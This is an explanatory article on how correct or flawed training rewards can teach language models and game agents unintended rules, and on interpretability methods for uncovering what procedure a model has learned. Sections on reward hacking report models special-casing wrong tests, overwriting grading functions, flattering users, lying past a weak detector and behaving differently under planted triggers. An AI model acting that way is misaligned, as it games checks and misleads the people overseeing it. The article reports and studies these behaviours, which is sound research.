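OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction in Codex. The instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, told the model never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant to the user's request.

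## When correct rewards still teach the wrong behaviour

The goblins spread because a reward favoured them, but a model can also develop bad habits when every reward is correct. A checker usually marks only the final answer, while the update changes the probability of everything the model wrote to reach it. A model may also get the same rewards in training by following any of several rules, which can then lead to different behaviour in use.

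### Right answers from unsound reasoning

A language model often writes some reasoning before its answer. The log-probability of the whole text is the sum of two parts:

log π(reasoning, answer) = log π(reasoning) + log π(answer | reasoning)

REINFORCE multiplies the gradient for every token in a response by the same reward, so rewarding an answer also reinforces the reasoning before it. On average, a way of reasoning becomes more common if it leads to right answers more often than the model's other reasoning does. If a model is right 60% of the time, a valid derivation that succeeds 90% of the time becomes more likely, and so does jumping to a memorised answer that succeeds equally often.

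Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied a 4-billion-parameter model trained with rewards for right final answers. They found six kinds of unsound solution that still reached the right answer. In one kind, the "miracle step", the right result appears suddenly after reasoning that doesn't lead to it. When the model had to answer without reasoning, its 64 most likely answers included the right one for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other faults. This suggests it was partly recalling answers. Mang and colleagues then trained with a reward that also scored the reasoning. After this training, the model solved 62.6% of AIME 2024 problems with valid reasoning at least once in 1,024 tries, compared with 26.7% after training on answers alone.

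Rewarding only the answer can still improve reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted a try as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were right, and found that this training raised the success rate for every number of tries up to 1,024. The two results are compatible because sound reasoning usually reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning, so training makes it more likely too.

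### A reward hacker trained on honest answers

Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues, who later published *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (2026), showed in 2025 that a bad habit can spread through good answers. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, Python problems along with some test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass the wrong test only by **special-casing** it, which means returning the expected output for that particular input instead of solving the problem. The experiment had four steps:

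1. Generate solutions with a system prompt (an instruction placed before the user's request) that told the model to pass the tests, by special-casing if necessary, or go unrewarded. With this prompt, 28% of solutions special-cased a test, according to a judge model.
2. Sample ten solutions per problem, select honest ones and filter out any remaining special-casing. This left 146 examples.
3. Fine-tune the model on those examples without the system prompt.
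4. Test the model on new problems of the same kind.

After training only on honest solutions with the system prompt removed, the model special-cased tests significantly more often than before. When training kept the prompt, special-casing became rarer. Both runs used the same solutions, so removing the prompt must have made the difference.

Training probably passed on the wrong behaviour through the reasoning in the examples. In half of the honest examples, the reasoning mentioned a test case. In 32% it stated an intention to pass the tests, and in 20% it noted that a test was wrong. In one example, the model considered adding a condition to satisfy the wrong tests but wrote a correct function instead. Most examples were less suspicious. The researchers drew ten at random and judged two suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent.

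Some invented numbers show how honest examples can have this effect. Suppose the model reasons about passing tests in 60% of its solutions with the system prompt and in 10% without it, and half of the solutions with such reasoning special-case a test. With the prompt, 30% of solutions then special-case. After these are filtered out, 30 of the remaining 70 solutions, or 43%, still contain the reasoning. Training on them without the prompt pushes the share of such reasoning from 10% towards 43%. It also teaches the model to follow that reasoning with honest code. But if the share reached 43%, then even if the chance of special-casing after such reasoning fell from 50% to 25%, the overall rate of special-casing would rise from 5% to about 11%.

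By the same calculation, special-casing should fall in a model that already reasons about tests most of the time, because it has only the honest code left to learn. Azarbal and colleagues saw both effects when they trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's solutions. Special-casing rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started with high rates. In every model, special-casing was more common after this training than after training with the prompt in place.

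These runs also tested another explanation, subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text that may not show it openly. The researchers expected this to happen only when the text came from the same base model as the one being trained. Since the effect also appeared in other models, subliminal learning can't be the whole cause, though it may have added to the effect in GPT-4o-mini, where the effect was strongest.

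One reader suggested that the judge used for filtering might have missed some special-casing. Azarbal replied that the dataset was small enough to check many examples by hand, and that the team had found and removed two or three that the judge missed. The effect had also first appeared in a multiple-choice version, where the model picked one of two programs and no judge was needed. Another reader suspected that filtering had left mainly problems that were hard to special-case. Azarbal answered that, with ten samples per problem, there were usually honest solutions even to problems where special-casing was common.

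The most useful missing control is a run on the same programs with the reasoning deleted. Several readers asked for one, and Azarbal agreed it would be valuable. Without it, the reasoning is the best explanation but is unproven. The researchers tested only this coding task and its multiple-choice version, and they doubted that the mechanism explains why leading models exploit rewards today.

Other evidence suggests that text about cheating can change a model's behaviour even when it contains no examples of cheating. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on invented documents about Anthropic's model Claude. One large model exploited its instructions in 4.7% of responses before this training, 9.1% after training on documents that described Claude as often doing so, and 3.5% after training on documents that described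 it as never doing so. Both sets of documents used the related keywords about equally often, so the documents' claims, and not just their topic, affected behaviour. More realistic training afterwards removed most of the worst effects and weakened the rest.

### Changing the prompt in the other direction

If dropping a prompt can make honest examples harmful, adding one might make a flawed reward less harmful. This is the idea of **recontextualisation**, which has three repeated steps:

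1. Generate answers with a neutral prompt, or one that discourages the bad behaviour.
2. Score the answers with the usual reward.
3. Update the model as if it had written those answers in response to a prompt that permits or requests the bad behaviour.

In one experiment, GPT-4.1-mini answered requests that came with a crude measure of quality, such as the presence of certain keywords. The researchers sampled 50 answers per request and fine-tuned the model on the one that scored highest on that measure. The table sets the results beside those of the honest-answers experiment:

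| Training answers | Prompt for generating | Prompt for training | Cheating afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest only | Encourages cheating | Neutral | Rises |
| Honest only | Encourages cheating | Encourages cheating | Falls |
| Best by a crude measure | Neutral | Neutral | Rises |
| Best by a crude measure | Neutral | Encourages cheating | Falls |

Within each pair of rows, only the prompts differ. The scoring is the same, so the difference in results must come from a part of the training procedure other than the reward. With the crude measure, using any single prompt for both steps made cheating more common, even if the prompt forbade it. The training prompt had to be more permissive than the other one to avoid this increase.

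According to *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, the method also stopped models from learning to write special cases to pass incorrect tests, overwrite the functions that graded their code, and flatter users.

A fifth experiment shows why such results need controls. The researchers used GRPO to train a model with a reward that favoured lies a weak lie detector missed. Recontextualisation reduced lying, but they later found that random prompts worked about as well. Swapping the prompts had pushed many answers outside GRPO's clipping range, so those answers no longer affected the update. Lying fell because the training was weaker, and the meaning of the prompts had little effect.

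In the flattery experiment, the model scored about 55.5% on a test of following precise instructions after training with recontextualisation, compared with 57.6% after ordinary training. Recontextualisation can also do slightly worse than ordinary training when the reward is already good. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, ordinary training cut the share of deceptive answers from 11.2% to 4.4%, and recontextualisation cut it to 6.0%.

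A greater worry is that the model keeps the bad behaviour and shows it only with certain prompts. The evidence comes from a related method, **inoculation prompting**, which asks for the bad behaviour during training and removes the request when the model is used. The request is either present both when responses are generated and when the model is trained on them, or added to existing data. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) notes that Anthropic has used the method in training Claude models, and that it protects only partly against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that the prompt must describe the behaviour to be effective. But *conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* reports that training with even an arbitrary fixed prompt can tie a learned trait to that prompt, so the trait seems to disappear when the prompt is removed.

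*Conditional misalignment* (2026) gives an example using training data that could lead a model to identify as Adolf Hitler. After inoculation with one prompt, no model did so by default, but the rate was 90% when the prompt was restored. Azarbal and colleagues checked for this by testing their models with prompts that encouraged cheating. Cheating was more common with those prompts than with neutral ones, but recontextualisation still reduced it, and by a larger proportion.

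### The agent that ran past the coin

Rival rules were a problem in game-playing agents before anyone studied them in chatbots. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 levels of CoinRun, a game in which a character starts on the left and must reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. The agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end, so "go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward on every training level.

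When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging enemies on the way. This is **goal misgeneralisation**, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues something other than what its designers rewarded.

A success rate can hide the problem unless it is compared with a simple baseline. When Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, their agent collected 59.13% of randomly placed coins. A simple program that only moved and jumped to the right collected 55.50%, because many coins lay in its path.

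The agent's behaviour fitted the rule "go right", but it might instead have been heading for the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going right.

Small changes to the training levels largely fixed the agent. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of them greatly reduced the failure. If "go right" collects about 55% of random coins, its success rate in such training is less than one percentage point below that of "go to the coin", yet that gap was enough to favour the intended rule. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. All these runs used the same reward and differed only in their levels.

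Sometimes the goal isn't specific enough to determine which rule is right. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered, so the designers would have to decide that before they could call the choice a mistake.

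### Rival rules in language models

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) adapted the coin experiment to language models in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned school mathematics problems into four-option questions and always made option A the right answer in training. Every reward was correct, but choosing A without reading the question received the same reward as solving it.

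After the biased training, Qwen2.5-1.5B was tested on 135 new problems with the options shuffled. It chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right. When trained on shuffled options instead, the same model got 67% right. Some larger Qwen models kept high accuracy despite the biased training, so different models learned different rules from the same reward.

Models sometimes reasoned their way to the right answer and then chose a wrong option, so the failure was not simply a loss of ability. One model worked out that the answer was 2, which was option D, and then chose A. A judge found that Qwen2.5-3B's reasoning supported the right answer but the model chose a wrong one on 66% of problems. A stricter check, which used only the final number in the reasoning, gave a figure of 19%.

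Mishra and colleagues also asked the models to choose between a career killing people and honest work. The biased Qwen2.5-1.5B chose killing in 84% of 50 samples when killing was option A and in none when it was option B. Swapping the options showed that the model was choosing by position and had not learned to prefer crime.

When two rules earn equal rewards, the one that starts out more common has an advantage. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a model that mixes fixed rules. If rule i has share w and average reward r, and the whole mixture earns r̄, training changes the rule's log-weight at the rate w · (r − r̄), so the more common of two equally rewarded rules grows faster.

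Suppose two rules start with 30% and 10% shares of a system's behaviour. Both are always right in training, and the remaining behaviour is always wrong. By the time the average reward reaches 99%, these equations give the first rule a share of 95% and the second 4%. If the first rule is a shortcut and the second is the intended rule, training has nearly eliminated the intended rule even though every reward was correct.

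Barzdukas and colleagues also built an extreme case by teaching a model two personas. "Alice" answered questions marked "Distribution: A" and refused those marked B, while "Bob" did the opposite. They then rewarded correct answers to A questions only. Accuracy on those rose from 40% to 63%, but accuracy on the same questions marked B fell from 40% to zero. Because the researchers planted the personas, the result shows that such a failure is possible, not that it is common.

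### How to separate rival rules

These experiments suggest a general test for a trained model:

1. **List the rules that would have earned the same reward in training.** Include cheap ones based on position, length, format or leaked hints.
2. **Build inputs on which the rules disagree.** For example, *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) removed or falsified a hint that gave away the answer, and a model that had learned to copy the hint then failed.
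3. **Include inputs on which the rules agree.** If the model fails on these too, it may have lost the ability to do the task. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) made this check, and also measured how well its agents achieved the suspected wrong goal.
4. **Work out how each rule would score by luck,** as Armstrong and colleagues did with the program that always went right.
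5. **Compare the model's answers with each rule's predictions,** and repeat the test on several training runs.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) show in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* why the last step needs several runs. They trained 270 small networks to classify strings of brackets. Each training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was correctly nested, or had unequal numbers. A network could therefore succeed by counting brackets or by checking the nesting. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on data of this kind. On strings with equal numbers but incorrect nesting, some followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule, depending on the number of layers, the training settings and the random seed.

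A third group did neither. On the unfamiliar strings, these networks accepted anything that began with an opening bracket. Nobody would have put this rule on the list, because it gives the wrong answer for half of the invalid strings in training. The networks used it only on strings unlike those they had trained on. The choice of test strings determines whether anyone would notice:

| String | Equal numbers? | Correctly nested? | Starts with an opening bracket? |
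|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `(()` | No | No | Yes |
| `)(` | Yes | No | No |
| `())(` | Yes | No | Yes |

If every test string were like `)(`, a network that looked only at the first bracket would appear to check the nesting. Strings like `())(` would show that it doesn't, because they start with an opening bracket but are incorrectly nested.

Listing more rules does not remove this difficulty. For any finite set of tests, some other rule agrees with the intended one on every test but differs elsewhere. An example is "solve the problem unless the prompt contains a certain phrase", where no test contains that phrase. Testing on random inputs helps only if the phrase is common enough. If it appears in one input in 1,000, 1,000 random tests have a 37% chance of missing it.

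Some triggers can't appear in ordinary test data. Barzdukas and colleagues built another model whose behaviour depended on the year given in the task. Training it on tasks marked 2025 improved its performance on those tasks, but it still underperformed on tasks marked 2026 and 2027. Training it on 2026 tasks then improved its performance on those, but not on tasks marked 2027.

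## Finding out what procedure the trained model has learned

As the bracket-checking networks showed, models that do equally well on familiar inputs can follow different rules. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-2 learned to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative partly from the actors' names. It classified reviews reliably, but replacing an actor's name with one linked to the opposite verdict often flipped its answer.

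An engineer who suspected that the actors' names affected the model's output could have confirmed it by testing. To find rules that nobody suspects, researchers look inside the network and try to work out what its parts compute.

### Modular addition

The best-studied case is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number n. On a 12-hour clock, for example, five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because 14 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 2. There are only n² possible pairs of inputs, so researchers can check a small network's answer to every one.

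Trained networks place each number at an angle on a circle, like the hours on a clock face. Researchers have given rival accounts of the next step:

- In the **clock** account, the network adds the two angles. On a 12-hour face, 1 is at 30° and 5 is at 150°, and the total of 180° is the position of 6.
- In the **pizza** account, the network averages the two points. The midpoint between 1 and 5 lies in the direction of 3, at 90°, and doubling that angle also gives the position of 6.

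The clock method has to multiply coordinates, because cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) notes that the pizza method only has to add them. On a single circle, adding doesn't work for opposite numbers, such as 0 and 6, because their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. Networks use several circles with different spacings, so a pair that is opposite on one circle may not be opposite on another. Zhong and colleagues found in 2023 that the training settings affect which method a network learns, and that one network can contain both.

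*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that both methods are versions of one algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, many numbers below 91 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, but only 10 also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

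In the networks' approximate version, each circle favours a set of answers without strictly excluding the rest. The score for a possible answer k is roughly

sum over frequencies f of cos( 2πf(k − a − b)/n )

where a and b are the numbers to add and the frequency f sets the spacing on one circle. Every cosine equals 1 at the right answer. If n is 59 and the network uses only the frequency 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.994, so a small error could change the result. With the frequencies 1 and 8, the right answer scores 2 and the best wrong answer 1.68. McCracken and colleagues prove that a number of random frequencies proportional to log n is enough for a clear margin, and the number that networks learned grew at about that rate.

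They also fitted simple wave formulas to the neurons, the network's individual units, and replaced the neurons' activity with the formulas' output. Accuracy mostly stayed perfect across clock networks, pizza networks and plainer designs with one to four layers. The simplest networks use every possible frequency (29 when n is 59), and nobody knows why adding a layer reduces this to a handful.

Whether the clock and the pizza are one procedure or two depends on the purpose of the description. McCracken and colleagues compare them to two programs that run the same search with different data structures. The shared algorithm explains why the networks get the right answers and why extra frequencies make them more reliable, but it is too abstract to predict which pairs of numbers a network is most likely to get wrong, because only the pizza's signal fades when the numbers are nearly opposite.

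### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

In modular addition, the network's method was unfamiliar but correct for every input. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied a model whose method worked for one task but failed on a closely related one. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where the planets would be next. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

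Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a model that already used these quantities should learn to predict forces from a few examples. They trained the model further on 1% of the forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly.

They then trained it on forces from thousands of solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. The same program recovered Newton's law every time from a simple model that had the true masses, positions and velocities, so the search method did not cause the wrong formulas.

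This test shows how the model learns a new task, which is only indirect evidence about how it predicts orbits. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) looked at the model's internal activity. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started with no information about which bins were neighbours. Even after training, its internal map of positions was rough, which would make distances, and therefore forces, hard to compute.

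Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on single planets with ordinary numerical coordinates, and varied how many past positions the model could use. They then measured how much of the variation in each quantity a linear formula could recover from the network's activity:

| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

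Given a long history of the planet's positions, the model apparently fits an ellipse to the path and continues it, much as Kepler described orbits before Newton explained them. Given two positions, it apparently uses the force to predict the next one. These measurements show that the information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it.

The models with longer histories also predicted orbits more accurately, so Newton's law was not the better procedure for that goal. Neither study simulated planets pulling on one another, so every path was an ellipse and training did not favor computing forces over fitting an ellipse. Fitting an ellipse would fail if a passing star disturbed the planet.

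### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models completed arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =". They used **activation patching**, which replaces one component's activity with its activity on a different prompt and measures how the answer changes. In Llama3-8B, the components identified as important accounted for 96% of the model's performance on these problems. In the layers that produce the answer, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to get most problems right.

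A recognisable pattern appeared in 91% of these neurons. One became active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it slightly raised the probability of answers in that range. Other neurons responded to features such as whether the first number was even. The model answers 158 because many such rules each raise that answer's probability slightly, rather than because any single rule produces it.

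Disabling all the neurons for one kind of rule lowered accuracy, which started at 95%, by an average of 29 percentage points on sums to which the rule applied, and by less on other sums. On average, more rules applied to the sums the model got wrong than to those it got right, but their combined push towards the right answer was slightly weaker. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models used a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or plain memorisation.

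### Testing a proposed algorithm by intervention

Disabling neurons shows that they matter, but a stricter test predicts exactly how the output should change. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, used such a test to find out how Llama-3.1-8B works out which month is six months after August. The model represents months on a circle, so it might move six places around a circle of twelve. Alternatively, it might turn August into 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 into February. The test has four steps:

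1. **Propose an algorithm and list its variables.** Here they are the starting month, the number of months to add, and the result.
2. **Map each variable to a part of the network.** An automated search looks for a small set of directions in the network's activity that carries the variable. For months, eight directions worked best.
3. **Intervene on that part.** For example, run the model on "six months after October", copy the activity that carries the month, and insert it into a run on "two months after April".
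4. **Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction.** The model should now answer December, which is two months after October. The share of such predictions that come true is the **interchange intervention accuracy**.

Swapping either input just before the main computation in layer 18 gave the predicted answer more than 95% of the time. Just after it, swapping the month usually failed, while swapping the result worked almost every time. The model therefore combines the two inputs in layer 18, but that is consistent with both accounts.

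To test whether the model adds ordinary numbers or moves around a circle of twelve, Feucht and colleagues copied the activity holding its result for "six months after August" into an ordinary addition problem. If the model adds ordinary numbers, the output should be 14, but if it moves around a circle, the copied activity should not distinguish 14 from 2. The model gave the ordinary sum in over 60% of such swaps, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. It never answered with a month. Copying in the other direction, from "6+8=" into a question about months, produced February about as reliably as the model normally answers such questions.

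The test also showed where the model went wrong on questions like "twenty months after October". In 63% of swaps on these questions, the copied result was the correct sum, which is 30 in this example. The model had often added correctly but then failed to convert the sum into the right month, here June, so better addition would not have helped.

The same 28 neurons added numbers, months, weekdays and hours. They form groups, each of which tracks where the sum falls in a repeating cycle of 2, 5, 10 or another round number. A neuron in the group for 10 might seem to follow a narrow rule, such as "the answer ends in 4", but the groups together determine the sum. Some of the narrow rules that Nikankin and colleagues found may therefore be parts of a more systematic method. This evidence covers only addition, and other mechanisms may be involved, given the failed swaps.

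Researchers have made similar interventions on less mathematical tasks. Queloz and Beckmann describe a case in which researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a pregnant patient's symptoms and asked which other symptom to check. It suggested visual disturbances, a sign of pre-eclampsia, although the prompt had not named that disease. When they suppressed the activity that represented pre-eclampsia, the model suggested decreased appetite, which fitted another diagnosis. The intervention shows that the model used its representation of pre-eclampsia to choose its answer in this case, but not that it always does so.

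### Several algorithms can pass the same test

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) object in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that incompatible algorithms can pass these tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Of the several algorithms that compute XOR, one checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, and another checks whether only the first is 1 or only the second is.

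The network was small enough for an extensive search. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to map them onto the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. They also found 85 parts of the network that computed XOR perfectly by themselves, with an average of more than 500 consistent interpretations each. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number but did not solve the problem.

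Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found something similar in GPT-2, a real language model that is much larger and has learned many more tasks. The task they studied was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. They found two sets of connections, or circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that each did the task perfectly with every other connection switched off. The two circuits shared only 96 connections, about as many as would be expected by chance. Chen and colleagues conclude that such circuits are real, but that each is only one of many ways the model can do the task.

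Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies:

- **Accept more than one explanation.** An explanation may be good enough if it lets engineers predict and control the model.
- **Make the test stricter.** An explanation could also have to account for the parts of the network that it leaves out. Choosing the simplest explanation is not enough, because several can be almost equally simple.
- **Combine different kinds of evidence.** An explanation that passes several unrelated tests deserves more trust than one that passes a single test.

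The first reply is often enough for checking a procedure against a goal. All correct XOR algorithms give the same outputs on the four possible inputs, so someone who only needs XOR has no reason to choose between them. The choice matters when the remaining candidates would give different answers on inputs that the goal covers. Engineers can then test those inputs, or find an intervention whose result would differ between the candidates, as Feucht and colleagues did with 14 and 2.

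A model can have several equally good circuits for the same task, which also limits what engineers can learn by monitoring a circuit they trust. Queloz and Beckmann point out that if the trusted circuit is inactive on some input, the model may be using one of the others.

### When a bundle of heuristics is good enough

Finding heuristics inside a model does not prove that it has learned the wrong procedure. Queloz and Beckmann give the example of Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates that the sum is near 92. Another uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. Neither path is enough alone, but together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

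This combination is reliable when the last digit is right and the estimate is off by less than 5, because the nearest number with that last digit is then always the correct sum. If the estimate were 89 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, which is wrong. An engineer could check all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers to see whether the estimate stays close enough. If the error grows with the size of the numbers, the same heuristics will fail on sums of larger numbers.

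Asking the model would not have revealed this. Claude said it had added the ones, carried, and then added the tens, which works but is not the method it had used.

An engineer can check other heuristics the same way, by working out which inputs the combined rules would get wrong, then asking whether the goal includes those inputs and how many errors it allows. The actor-name rule fails if the goal is to classify reviews of any film, because a good actor can appear in a bad one. Fitting an ellipse is adequate for predicting undisturbed orbits but not for predicting forces. The narrow arithmetic rules may be acceptable for rough answers, particularly when computing power is limited, but not when every sum must be exact.

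In a less obvious case, Vafa and colleagues took a model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello and trained it further to reconstruct the board. It often got squares wrong, but the incorrect boards frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real ones. A model that keeps only enough information to choose legal moves may miscount the pieces.

Mistakes do not prove that a model lacks a sound procedure. Ku and colleagues borrow a distinction from cognitive science between competence, the underlying ability, and performance, the observed behaviour. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues trained a model to predict the turns of Manhattan taxis. It almost always made legal turns, but some of its routes implied streets that could not exist, and it did badly when forced to take detours. They concluded that it had not learned the street map.

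Queloz and Beckmann report that they and a colleague later recovered an accurate map from the model's activity. The fault was in how the model tracked the taxi's position on that map. On unfamiliar routes, the signal for the correct intersection was too weak, and the model sometimes acted as if the taxi were somewhere else. An engineer should therefore try to improve this tracking, for instance by training the model on more detours, before trying to teach it the map again.
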